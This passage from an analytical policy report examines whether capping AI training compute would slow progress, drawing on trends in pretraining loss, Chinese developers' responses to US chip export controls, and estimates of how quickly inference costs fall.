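METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then fitted two straight lines to 13 of these models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity, the usual form of the measure, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the probability that models gave the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and has risen at a rate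 of about 17% a year since. Standard scaling laws predict that progress will slow down.

A more ordinary explanation than the agents is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of human research and then caught up on compute it had not been using. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date fits the bend in METR's graph well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also notes that OpenAI's loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so the slow early line partly reflects a stall.

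The blogger nostalgebraist makes a similar argument about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. OpenAI's scores also sped up this way in 2024, when agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's speedup could therefore be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, appearing a year later than at OpenAI.

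The measurement is also in doubt. Mowshowitz reports Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact, and OpenAI concedes that the test set is small. The worry that newer models only look better because they trained on more code seems less serious. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and miscellaneous data, and the three sets of results correlated strongly.

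The biggest problem with applying METR's finding to a training cap is that OpenAI's training runs were growing over the same months. A capped developer could repeat only the acceleration that came from better methods, and a loss curve alone does not separate that from the effect of larger runs. The finding is a reason to take the research route seriously, but it doesn't measure how fast a capped developer would improve.

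### Rising capability under a fixed cap

Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given result, so a run at a fixed cap would achieve more every year. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a run at the cap would match today's 10^27 run after a little over six years. If agents doubled the pace of research, making the gain ninefold a year, it would take about three years.

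The threefold figure may be too high for small runs. Patel and Han trained combinations of published model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP per run. At that size, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, it would take about eleven years to make up for a thousandfold cut in training compute.

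Patel and Han argue that the main value of better model designs was in making huge runs possible, which would be little use to a capped developer. Better data may help such a developer more. Patel and Han suspect that small models benefit most from careful data selection, because these models have no capacity to waste on poor text. Data selection also suits agents, which can train a small model on each candidate dataset and compare the scores.

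Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers the fact that many methods work better in larger training runs. In a hypothetical example, mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, reduces the compute needed 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and 4-fold at 10^25. Davidson thinks this dependence on scale would slow research only slightly if compute stayed constant, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. A cap that cut runs a thousandfold would be a much larger change. Some methods developed for frontier runs would lose much of their value at first, and researchers would have to look for ones that work at the permitted size.

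Models also improve after pretraining. Using the same 19 models, Ivanov estimated that capability at a constant pretraining loss rose by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best openly downloadable models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress would have remained if the loss had not changed (95% interval 35% to 75%). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with the difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

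Ivanov cautions that the estimate may not carry over to the leading closed models. It could also mislead in either direction about a FLOP cap. The models in the sample came out while developers were using more and more reinforcement learning, which the MIRI draft would also limit. On the other hand, loss could keep falling under a FLOP cap, which is one argument for pacing development by loss, as Pachocki proposes. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies for Anthropic that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's position, a limit on pretraining would also give laboratories time to find better ways to train.

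### Whether experiments would run short

Research needs compute for experiments, and OpenAI expects compute to become a more important constraint as agents remove others. A cap on the size of training runs would ease this constraint. Today, a realistic test of a new method for Astra's successor would occupy a large part of OpenAI's fleet. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a fleet the size of Colossus 2 at half speed could complete about 65 maximum-size runs a day, or about 6,500 runs just under 10^22 FLOP, the threshold below which the MIRI draft requires no approval. These runs would be only about a hundred times smaller than the largest legal run, so their results should carry over to it fairly well. Even much smaller experiments can be informative. The optimiser Muon proved effective in contests to train a 124-million-parameter model quickly on eight H100s, and was later used to train Kimi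 K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the share of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59.2% in a week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models, and total use hardly changed.

The MIRI draft tries to block the research route by directly restricting work on better algorithms, and this restriction would matter more than its limit on run size. A cap on the share of chips used for research, as Lifland and colleagues propose, would constrain experiments more than a limit on run size. Their split leaves 5% of the chips to cover the developer's training runs, its experiments and the agents that design them. On a fleet like Colossus 2, that is enough for about three runs of 10^24 FLOP a day if the agents use none of it.

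## Have developers already shifted towards inference, and did scarcity cause it?

No government has capped training compute, so the closest thing to a test of how developers would respond is to compare companies that can buy almost any chip with companies that can't. American developers' AI compute has grown several-fold each year, while American export controls make the best chips illegal or difficult for Chinese developers to get. If scarcity moves compute from training to inference, Chinese developers should have shifted earlier and further than American ones.

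### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI could have done a larger training run in 2025 but chose a smaller one. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released that August, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. No earlier GPT model had used less than its predecessor.

Epoch AI explains the choice with rough figures. Until reasoning models appeared in September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. At that ratio, GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. The new techniques made post-training so much more effective that a $20 million base model with $2 million of post-training could perform as well, cutting the total cost from $202 million to $22 million. Tripling post-training compute had also become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and cost about a hundredth as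 much.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. But tests on a larger model take more time and compute, and good post-training data takes time to design and collect. OpenAI was also in a hurry because Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted by Transformer, believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's inferiority to Claude 3.6 Sonnet as a disaster. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to serve, but is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

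By this account, OpenAI was short of time, data and compute for experiments, but it had enough chips for a larger final run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's disclosed data centre capacity that the company had about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI therefore trained a smaller flagship model in a year when its computing power grew about fourfold.

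The break with the trend was also short. Each earlier GPT generation was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and Transformer calculates that a GPT-5 on that trend would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. About a year later, GPT-6 Astra used nearly that much for all of its training. OpenAI had postponed the large run while post-training still took little compute to scale, then returned to large runs. A developer under a training cap could also postpone a large run, but could not return to one later.

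### Most of the compute went to experiments

According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, media reports indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to inference or to the training runs behind released models. Epoch AI's illustrative figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining would be 4% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute that year. If the run cost nearly as much as Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at around $500 million, the share would still be under 10%.

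This makes it hard to see a shift from training to inference in a company's overall compute budget. If OpenAI had cancelled GPT-4.5's pretraining and used all of those chips to serve users, the inference share of its compute would have risen by a few percentage points at most. The estimate that inference took 44% of OpenAI's chips fits Epoch AI's finding for 2024 only if experiments took barely more than half, or if the inference share has risen since.

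### Smaller models, trained for longer

Model size is better evidence of a shift. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models get 42% smaller each year relative to the size that would be optimal for training alone. At that rate, models would go from the optimal size to a fifth of it in three years. With the same training compute, a model 42% smaller can be trained on 1.7 times as much text, so text per parameter triples every year.

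The reason to train a smaller model for longer is that it costs less to serve. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) adds the cost of inference to the standard pretraining recipe and concludes that a developer expecting about a billion requests should make this choice. Its 47 test models kept improving with up to 10,000 tokens of training text per parameter, 500 times the standard ratio.

If a model is widely used, extra training can soon save more compute than it uses. Under the standard recipe, a run of 10^25 FLOP produces a model with about 290 billion parameters, which uses about 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token it writes. By Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates, a model a fifth of that size could match it if trained with 16 times the compute. The smaller model takes an extra 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train but saves about 4.6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so it recovers the extra compute after about 325 trillion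 tokens. A billion people using 10,000 tokens a day each would reach that total in about a month. After a year, the developer would have saved a net 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP or so, more than Astra's training run used.

Developers are using more training than a given quality requires because it makes inference cheaper, so this trend doesn't show them replacing training with inference. It also doesn't show that they are short of compute. A company with plenty of chips has as much reason to do this as a company with few, since every chip costs money and could be used for something else. A training cap would favor using less training and more inference to reach the same quality, unless the developer planned to sample its model very heavily.

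### What the export controls restrict

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but the details have changed several times. Since November 2023, companies based in China have been covered by a licence requirement for advanced chips. The government loosened the controls in December 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip ever cleared for export to China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, writes that the administration acted partly out of concern that Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, was becoming a serious competitor. McGuire thinks the concern is mistaken and expects China's chip shortage to grow. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how the Commerce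 Department reviews licences for certain chips. In May 2026, the department confirmed that the 2023 requirement also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Until recently, Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. The best-known supplier is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that sells computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule against this practice, effective immediately. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes the rule as closing a loophole, but it is not a complete ban. It requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries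 to identify their end users, and it adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

The rule's effect will depend on whether data centres report honestly. Singapore has investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. The rule is also less than three weeks old, so all the evidence on Chinese developers' behaviour comes from the years when they could still rent Nvidia chips abroad.

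### How short of chips Chinese developers are

Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, summarising a November 2026 report, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. If Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the share is nearer 5%, so the 7% presumably rests on a lower estimate for Colossus 2. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, a twelfth of what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

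The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that holds a model's parameters beside the processor while the model runs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia's chips also do nearly three times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to reach nine by 2028. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

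Money is also short. DeepSeek raised $7 billion in its first round of outside funding, according to Fortune (2026), while Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing from July to September 2026 alone.

### What they have done about it

Many of the views on compute attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, come from a transcript, leaked in July, of a May 2026 investor meeting. Liang has not confirmed the transcript, and Fortune notes that Bloomberg had not verified it. DeepSeek paused its next fundraising round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports about the meeting, which suggests that at least some of the transcript is genuine.

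Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) summarizes Liang's view as that compute is the one thing keeping the best Chinese laboratories from catching their American rivals. In Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), however, Liang was asked whether DeepSeek would put more money into post-training, and he answered that it was limited by the time needed to produce high-quality data, not by money or chips. Half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. The two statements are compatible if chips limit the size of pretraining runs while data limits post-training. Liang also thought that Chinese companies were better at keeping costs down, because American companies don't have to and so never develop the skill.

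DeepSeek appears to divide its work by type of chip. Liang said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) finds that ratio reasonable for inference, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. Training depends more on raw arithmetic and fast communication across the whole cluster, and there one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips. Huawei chips also suit reinforcement learning, which is mostly text generation. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important training runs. Another reason for this preference, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, is that the software for Chinese chips is unstable, poorly documented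 and full of bugs.

DeepSeek's next data centre continues the pattern. TechNode (2026) reports that the company plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia and currently intends to use them only for inference. By Cunningham's ratios, those chips would match about 50,000 GB300s in inference but only 16,000 to 20,000 in training.

The shortage also affects which model DeepSeek can run. Cunningham estimates demand for DeepSeek's paid services at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. If the 16,000 Huawei chips ran only the large V4 Pro, they could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion, which might not be enough. If they ran mostly the smaller V4 Flash, they could process 11 to 17 trillion. Flash already handles an estimated 70% of DeepSeek's agent traffic.

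DeepSeek then improved Flash through post-training alone. The late July version has the same size and architecture as the April one, but DeepSeek says it substantially outperforms the preview version of V4 Pro on several agent and coding benchmarks. OpenAI had done much the same with GPT-5, but DeepSeek did it with a small fraction of OpenAI's chips.

Scarcity has not kept Chinese developers from large pretraining runs, however. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible and estimates that the run used 10^25 FLOP, which would have taken about 33 days. Kimi K3, Moonshot's flagship, probably took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming it was trained on as much text as LongCat.

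LongCat and K3 reduce compute by using only a small share of their parameters for each token. LongCat uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion, and K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. Training LongCat would have taken 33 times the compute if it used all its parameters for each token. This design also makes the rule about shrinking models harder to apply, because the result depends on which parameters are counted. LongCat was trained on about 22 tokens per parameter, close to the standard recipe, but about 730 per active parameter, which makes it look extremely overtrained.

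### Four months behind on a fraction of the compute

Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier with these methods. According to the June 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, the Epoch AI researchers Emberson and Edwards found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. The gap was slightly wider than in October 2025 and amounted to 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The frontier has gained an average of 14 points a year since 2024. At that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the frontier has recently been moving faster. The comparison is between open and closed models, not Chinese and American ones, but most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

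The gap in training compute is much larger. Astra's run was about 40 times the size of Cunningham's estimate for K3, which is a little over two years of growth at fivefold a year. Epoch AI's four-month lag predates Astra, so the two gaps don't cover the same models, but the lag would have to change a great deal to match the compute gap.

China's four-month lag is probably some evidence that a developer can do without most of its training compute. Better post-training, more efficient architectures and longer reasoning would all be available under a cap, and Cunningham points out that a compute threshold becomes a less reliable guide to a model's capability as designs like K3's spread. But Chinese developers can also train on the outputs of American models, read American research and copy approaches that American companies have already tested. Under a worldwide cap, nobody would be training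 at 10^27 FLOP, and companies could learn only from the uncapped models that already existed. How much the four-month lag depends on having a leader to follow is unknown, and this is the most important uncertainty in applying China's experience to a cap.

### Whether scarcity was the cause

American and Chinese developers both moved towards reasoning models, and the Americans moved first. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in a year when its compute roughly quadrupled, and DeepSeek followed with R1 a few months later. So scarcity was not necessary for the shift. The simplest explanation for both moves is that a new technique gave large gains for very little compute, and any developer with a decent base model would have wanted to use it.

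American companies are also an imperfect comparison group, because they are short of chips too. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, with demand for tokens growing faster than supply. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Even so, OpenAI carried out its largest training run that year. This fits the finding that final runs take a small share of a company's chips, since a company could make one big run even in a severe shortage if it cut back elsewhere.

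Scarcity may still have pushed Chinese developers further in a direction they would have taken anyway. The evidence that it had an effect is clearer for efficiency. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meituan all reduced the arithmetic that each token requires, and Liang, in his remark about American companies, attributes that skill directly to need. Cunningham concludes that the controls increasingly influence how Chinese developers design models and clusters, rather than whether they can build them.

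Three kinds of data would help to separate an effect of scarcity from the general trend:

- **Answer lengths at equal training compute.** Ruiloba Portilla's dataset contains both tokens and training compute. Sorting it by the developer's country would show whether Chinese models write longer answers than American models that had the same training compute and came out in the same half-year. If a shortage of training chips matters, they should. If the general trend explains everything, there should be no difference.
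- **Reactions to changes in supply.** The H200 decision loosened the controls and the November 2026 rule tightened them. If scarcity drives the choice, Chinese companies should scale up pretraining when Nvidia chips arrive and rely more on post-training and inference when they stop, while American companies carry on as before. The H200 decision is a weak test because American approval doesn't show how many chips arrived.
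- **Compute by purpose.** A few years of figures from one Chinese and one American company, split into pretraining, post-training, experiments and inference, would be worth more than any number of leaked transcripts. Neither side publishes them.

Even these would leave some doubt about the cause, because Chinese companies differ from American ones in money, data, and willingness to release their weights, as well as in chips.

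### Why a shortage differs from a cap

A training cap limits training compute but leaves developers their chips, which they can use for inference, whereas a chip shortage reduces the compute available for both. The rule for dividing a budget between training and inference gives the same ratio whatever the size of the budget, so a developer that loses half its chips should halve both and accept worse models or fewer users. Under a cap, the developer would want far more inference than before to make up for the lost training. In theory, then, a general shortage causes no shift towards inference, and failing to find one in China would be very weak evidence about the effects of a cap.

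Export controls cause some shift towards inference, because the chips that Chinese companies can buy are worse at training than at inference. On Cunningham's figures, a Huawei chip is about nine times weaker than Nvidia's best at training and three times weaker at inference, which makes training about three times as expensive relative to inference. With an exchange rate of 10, a developer that used only Huawei chips and wanted to keep the same quality would do about 40% less training and 70% more inference. A training cap would exert the same kind of pressure, but the pressure from export controls is tiny compared with that of a thousandfold cut. It is weaker still for a company like DeepSeek, which keeps some Nvidia chips for training. The pressure should grow by 2028 if Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte widens as Epoch AI expects.

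A chip shortage also sets no fixed limit on the size of a training run. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days for a run the size of K3's, while 50,000 GB300s could finish it in around five. A company short of chips can wait longer, rent chips abroad or design a sparser model. Meituan's run was ten times the Strict Threshold in the MIRI draft, so waiting another month would not have made it legal under that threshold.

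A chip shortage and a cap on the size of single runs would also affect experiments differently. Cunningham estimates that the final run may take a fifth or less of the compute a Chinese laboratory needs to develop a model, so a chip shortage mostly reduces the testing of new architectures, datasets and post-training methods. A cap would not restrict those experiments, and a capped American company would have far more chips for them than DeepSeek has ever had. Chinese developers' progress under the controls may therefore understate how quickly a capped developer with many chips could improve its methods, even though it overstates how well a developer could do with no leader to follow.

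## How fast is inference getting cheaper, and why?

The faster inference gets cheaper, the less a chip-production cap would restrict the use of AI, as long as the savings don't depend on new chips. Published estimates of how fast prices are falling range from under twofold to 900-fold a year, largely because researchers have measured different prices.

### Three prices

Developers usually sell access to their models at a price per million tokens. The price per token of the newest models has hardly fallen. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices and found that between January 2025 and July 2026, models already on sale got about 7% cheaper a year, while the average price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. According to the newsletter *How Agentic Work Broke Token Pricing*, OpenAI doubled its price per token between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic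 kept the same price for Claude Opus 4.7 but changed how its software splits text into tokens, which raised customers' bills by up to 35%.

The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which anyone sells a given level of performance. It falls much faster because cheaper new models keep reaching performance that used to require an expensive one.

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses to finish, so it can fall even when the price per token rises. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The number of tokens fell 8.6-fold but the cost fell only about threefold, because each token cost nearly three times as much. A threefold fall in eight months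 is about fivefold a year.

### Estimates of the fall

The best-known estimate, published by Epoch AI in 2025, is that the price of a given level of performance falls by a median of 50-fold a year, with a range of 9-fold to 900-fold across performance levels. For each level on six tests, Epoch AI listed the models that were the cheapest at that level when they came out, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their prices over time. Most prices were per million tokens, with input tokens counted three times as heavily as output tokens. Using only data from 2024 onward raised the median to 200-fold. Epoch AI left out reasoning models, because they write so many more tokens that a price per token would be misleading.

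Scher used a similar per-token measure and found a fall of about 82-fold a year. Ruiloba Portilla, who cites that figure, extended the analysis to the cost of running a whole set of tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and found a median fall of 73-fold a year. An average weighted toward the more precisely fitted lines was 32,000-fold, because the line for scores of 20 and above started with o1, which was expensive per token and generated many tokens. Without that line, the average was 27-fold.

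Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also measured the cost of running a whole test, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They fitted the equation

log(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, and c gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score. Among models that offered a better score or a lower price than anything before them, costs fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a practice version of the AIME maths competition. They fell 4.7-fold on the software bugs of SWE-bench Verified, but with only 13 data points, Gundlach and colleagues could not rule out that costs there had risen.

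The main 2026 update came in September, when Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI reported that the cost of inference was falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, their research tracks the cheapest way to complete a task across models, reasoning settings and token budgets since 2023.

Zhu's own index of quality-adjusted prices fell by only about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold. The estimate ranges from 29% to 59% depending on how Zhu handled errors in the benchmark scores. Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini went on sale. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

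| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Posted prices across the market, adjusted for quality | 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test at a constant score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cost of completing a task | 13-fold |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Cost of running a set of tests | 27-fold (weighted), 73-fold (median) |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Lowest price per token at a given score | 9- to 900-fold, median 50 |
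| Scher | Price per token | about 82-fold |

Zhu's figure is so low mainly because it covers the whole market, while the others follow the cheapest models, which most customers don't buy. Fortune (2026) reports that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp, a corporate spending platform, use open-source or Chinese models. Posted prices also leave out discounts. In the weeks after 1 August 2026, the effective price fell by 38% for OpenAI's customers and by 22% for Anthropic's. For a chip-production cap, the cheapest models are the better guide, since a company short of chips could move its users to them.

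### How three points on an exam can change the answer

Most of the remaining range comes from the choice of threshold. In a fit to Epoch AI's published prices, the price of a model that scores at least 50% on GPQA Diamond fell about 46-fold a year, while the price of one that scores at least 53% fell about 860-fold a year. That three-point difference in threshold is about the standard error of a single GPQA score in Epoch AI's own tests.

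Both lines end with the same model, Microsoft's Phi 4, which scored 53% and cost $0.12 per million tokens in December 2024. The 50% line starts with GPT-4 Turbo at $15 in November 2023, and the 53% line starts with GPT-4o at $7.50 in May 2024. On the 53% line, the price fell 62-fold in seven months, and the yearly rate assumes that it would have kept falling as fast for another five months. If Phi 4 had scored one point lower, the 53% line would have run through DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash instead, and the rate would have been about 150-fold per year.

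Prices also tend to fall faster at higher performance thresholds. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of the best GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Epoch AI set its thresholds at the scores of record-setting models, so each price trend starts at the launch price of a flagship with no competition at its level, and the price drops quickly once other companies catch up. Prices for older levels of performance have little room left to fall. A model as good as GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, cost $0.10 per million tokens in July 2024 and $0.07 in October.

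Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimate is so much lower than Epoch AI's: they counted the tokens used, their data start later, and they had almost ten times as many models per test. The last is the most convincing, because having more models makes it less likely that one cheap outlier like Phi 4 determines the slope. Starting later should have raised their estimate, since Epoch AI found that prices fell faster after January 2024. Counting tokens matters for reasoning models, but for ordinary models Epoch AI found that the cost of whole test runs had fallen about as fast as the price per token.

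For planning, the most defensible assumption is that inference for tasks near the frontier gets 5 to 13 times cheaper each year. The 50-fold annual median is for the price per token of ordinary chat models over two exceptional years.

### When each task takes more tokens

Suppose a task costs $1 today, and the price per token for the quality it needs falls 50-fold in a year. The task will then cost 2 cents if it uses the same number of tokens, but 60 cents if it uses thirty times as many, which would cancel most of the saving.

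A one-time thirtyfold increase in tokens per task only delays the fall in cost per task. Lower token prices offset the increase in about ten months if they drop 50-fold a year, or about sixteen months if they drop 13-fold. But if tokens per task rose thirtyfold every year while prices dropped 50-fold, a task that initially cost $1 would cost 36 cents after two years, compared with 0.04 cents if token use stayed constant.

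Nobody has published a consistent record of tokens per task over several years. Zhu had to use token counts from summer 2026 for every earlier month, and so could not establish whether the quality-adjusted cost of a completed task had fallen. The available evidence supports different conclusions depending on whether the quality of the work stays constant.

Models have been getting more concise at the same level of quality, for example on FrontierMath. Epoch AI also notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

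For people who always use the best model, inference has instead become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as developers offered larger models that reasoned for longer. At a constant cost, scores on GPQA Diamond rose only about half as fast. Some runs of SWE-bench Verified now cost thousands of dollars.

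Agents have pushed token use up further because they work in many steps. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, which summarises a talk by Artificial Analysis, reports 20 to 100 turns per task. At each turn, the model has to take account of all the earlier text. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, a 50-turn task produces 100,000 tokens of text, but the model rereads about 2.5 million. Prompt caching, which stores the results of earlier reading, avoids most of this work, and providers charge roughly a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens. Even at that price, the rereading costs about as much as 250,000 fresh input tokens.

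In a July 2026 talk, Cameron and Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis described professional tasks on which some models used over $20 of tokens per task. Developers have changed their pricing in response. The Decoder reports that GitHub began moving its Copilot assistant to usage-based billing in June 2026 because it had been charging roughly the same for a short question as for an hours-long programming session.

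### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the price fall by comparing closed models with open-weight ones. Many companies can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They attributed the part of the fall common to both kinds of model to better technology, and the rest to closed developers' shrinking margins. Then they divided out the improvement in chips. The table gives each factor's contribution to the yearly fall; the factors multiply to the total.

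| Cause | GPQA Diamond | Practice AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better models and serving software | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Thinner margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The margin figures are the least reliable, because each is the ratio of two uncertain estimates and closed developers may have better technology than open ones. Epoch AI looked for thinner margins in its 2025 data and found no clear evidence of them. The chip figure matters less. Epoch AI now estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which would reduce the 3.2 for GPQA only to 3.1. It found almost no gain until mid-2024, then a rough doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

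*Better models* covers smaller models of equal quality as well as shorter answers. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, released in September 2024, scored 64% on MMLU, compared with 44% for GPT-3, and has about 1/58 of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Between 2021 and 2024, the price of GPT-3-level performance fell 750-fold, from $60 to $0.08 per million tokens. If price is proportional to model size, the smaller model accounts for a factor of 58, and chips, software and margins account for the remaining factor of 13. Distillation has been one of the main ways to shrink models.

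Serving software matters because a chip can spend most of its time waiting for memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it needs about 15 milliseconds to read a model that takes up 50 billion bytes, and it has to do this for every token. Serving one user, it could write at most 67 tokens a second, with under 1% of its arithmetic capacity in use. Engineers have several ways to do better:

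- With batching, the chip handles many users' requests together and reads the parameters once for all of them. Fifty users would get about 3,300 tokens a second between them.
- In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If three guesses survive on average, the large model writes about three times as fast. This helps less when batching already keeps the chip busy, because the checks use extra arithmetic.
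- Lower precision means storing each parameter in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which halves or quarters the memory the chip has to read. Answers get worse if engineers go too far.
- Agents need software that reuses stored context. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes systems that send each conversation to the machine that holds its earlier results and move older results to cheaper memory.

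Price changes for unchanged models show roughly how much chips, software and margins can lower prices without smaller models. The lowest price for Llama 2 7B fell from $0.20 to $0.13 between December 2023 and April 2024, a rate of about threefold a year. Zhu finds that existing models now get only 7% cheaper a year, which suggests that costs are falling more slowly or that sellers are keeping the savings.

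### What would continue without new chips

If factories stopped making AI chips, better chips would no longer make inference cheaper. A cap that still allowed some production would preserve part of this gain, especially if the cap counted chips rather than computing capacity. Margins can't fall below zero for long, and a shortage would probably push them up, as the rise in chip rental prices in early 2026 suggests. The price of inference could then rise even while the compute per task kept falling.

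The remaining 3.2-fold a year could in principle continue on existing chips. Gundlach and colleagues' 90% interval for this figure is 1.5 to 6.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that 3.2 is close to the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for pretraining. This is some evidence for the figure, because many of the same improvements, such as better training data, should help with both pretraining and inference.

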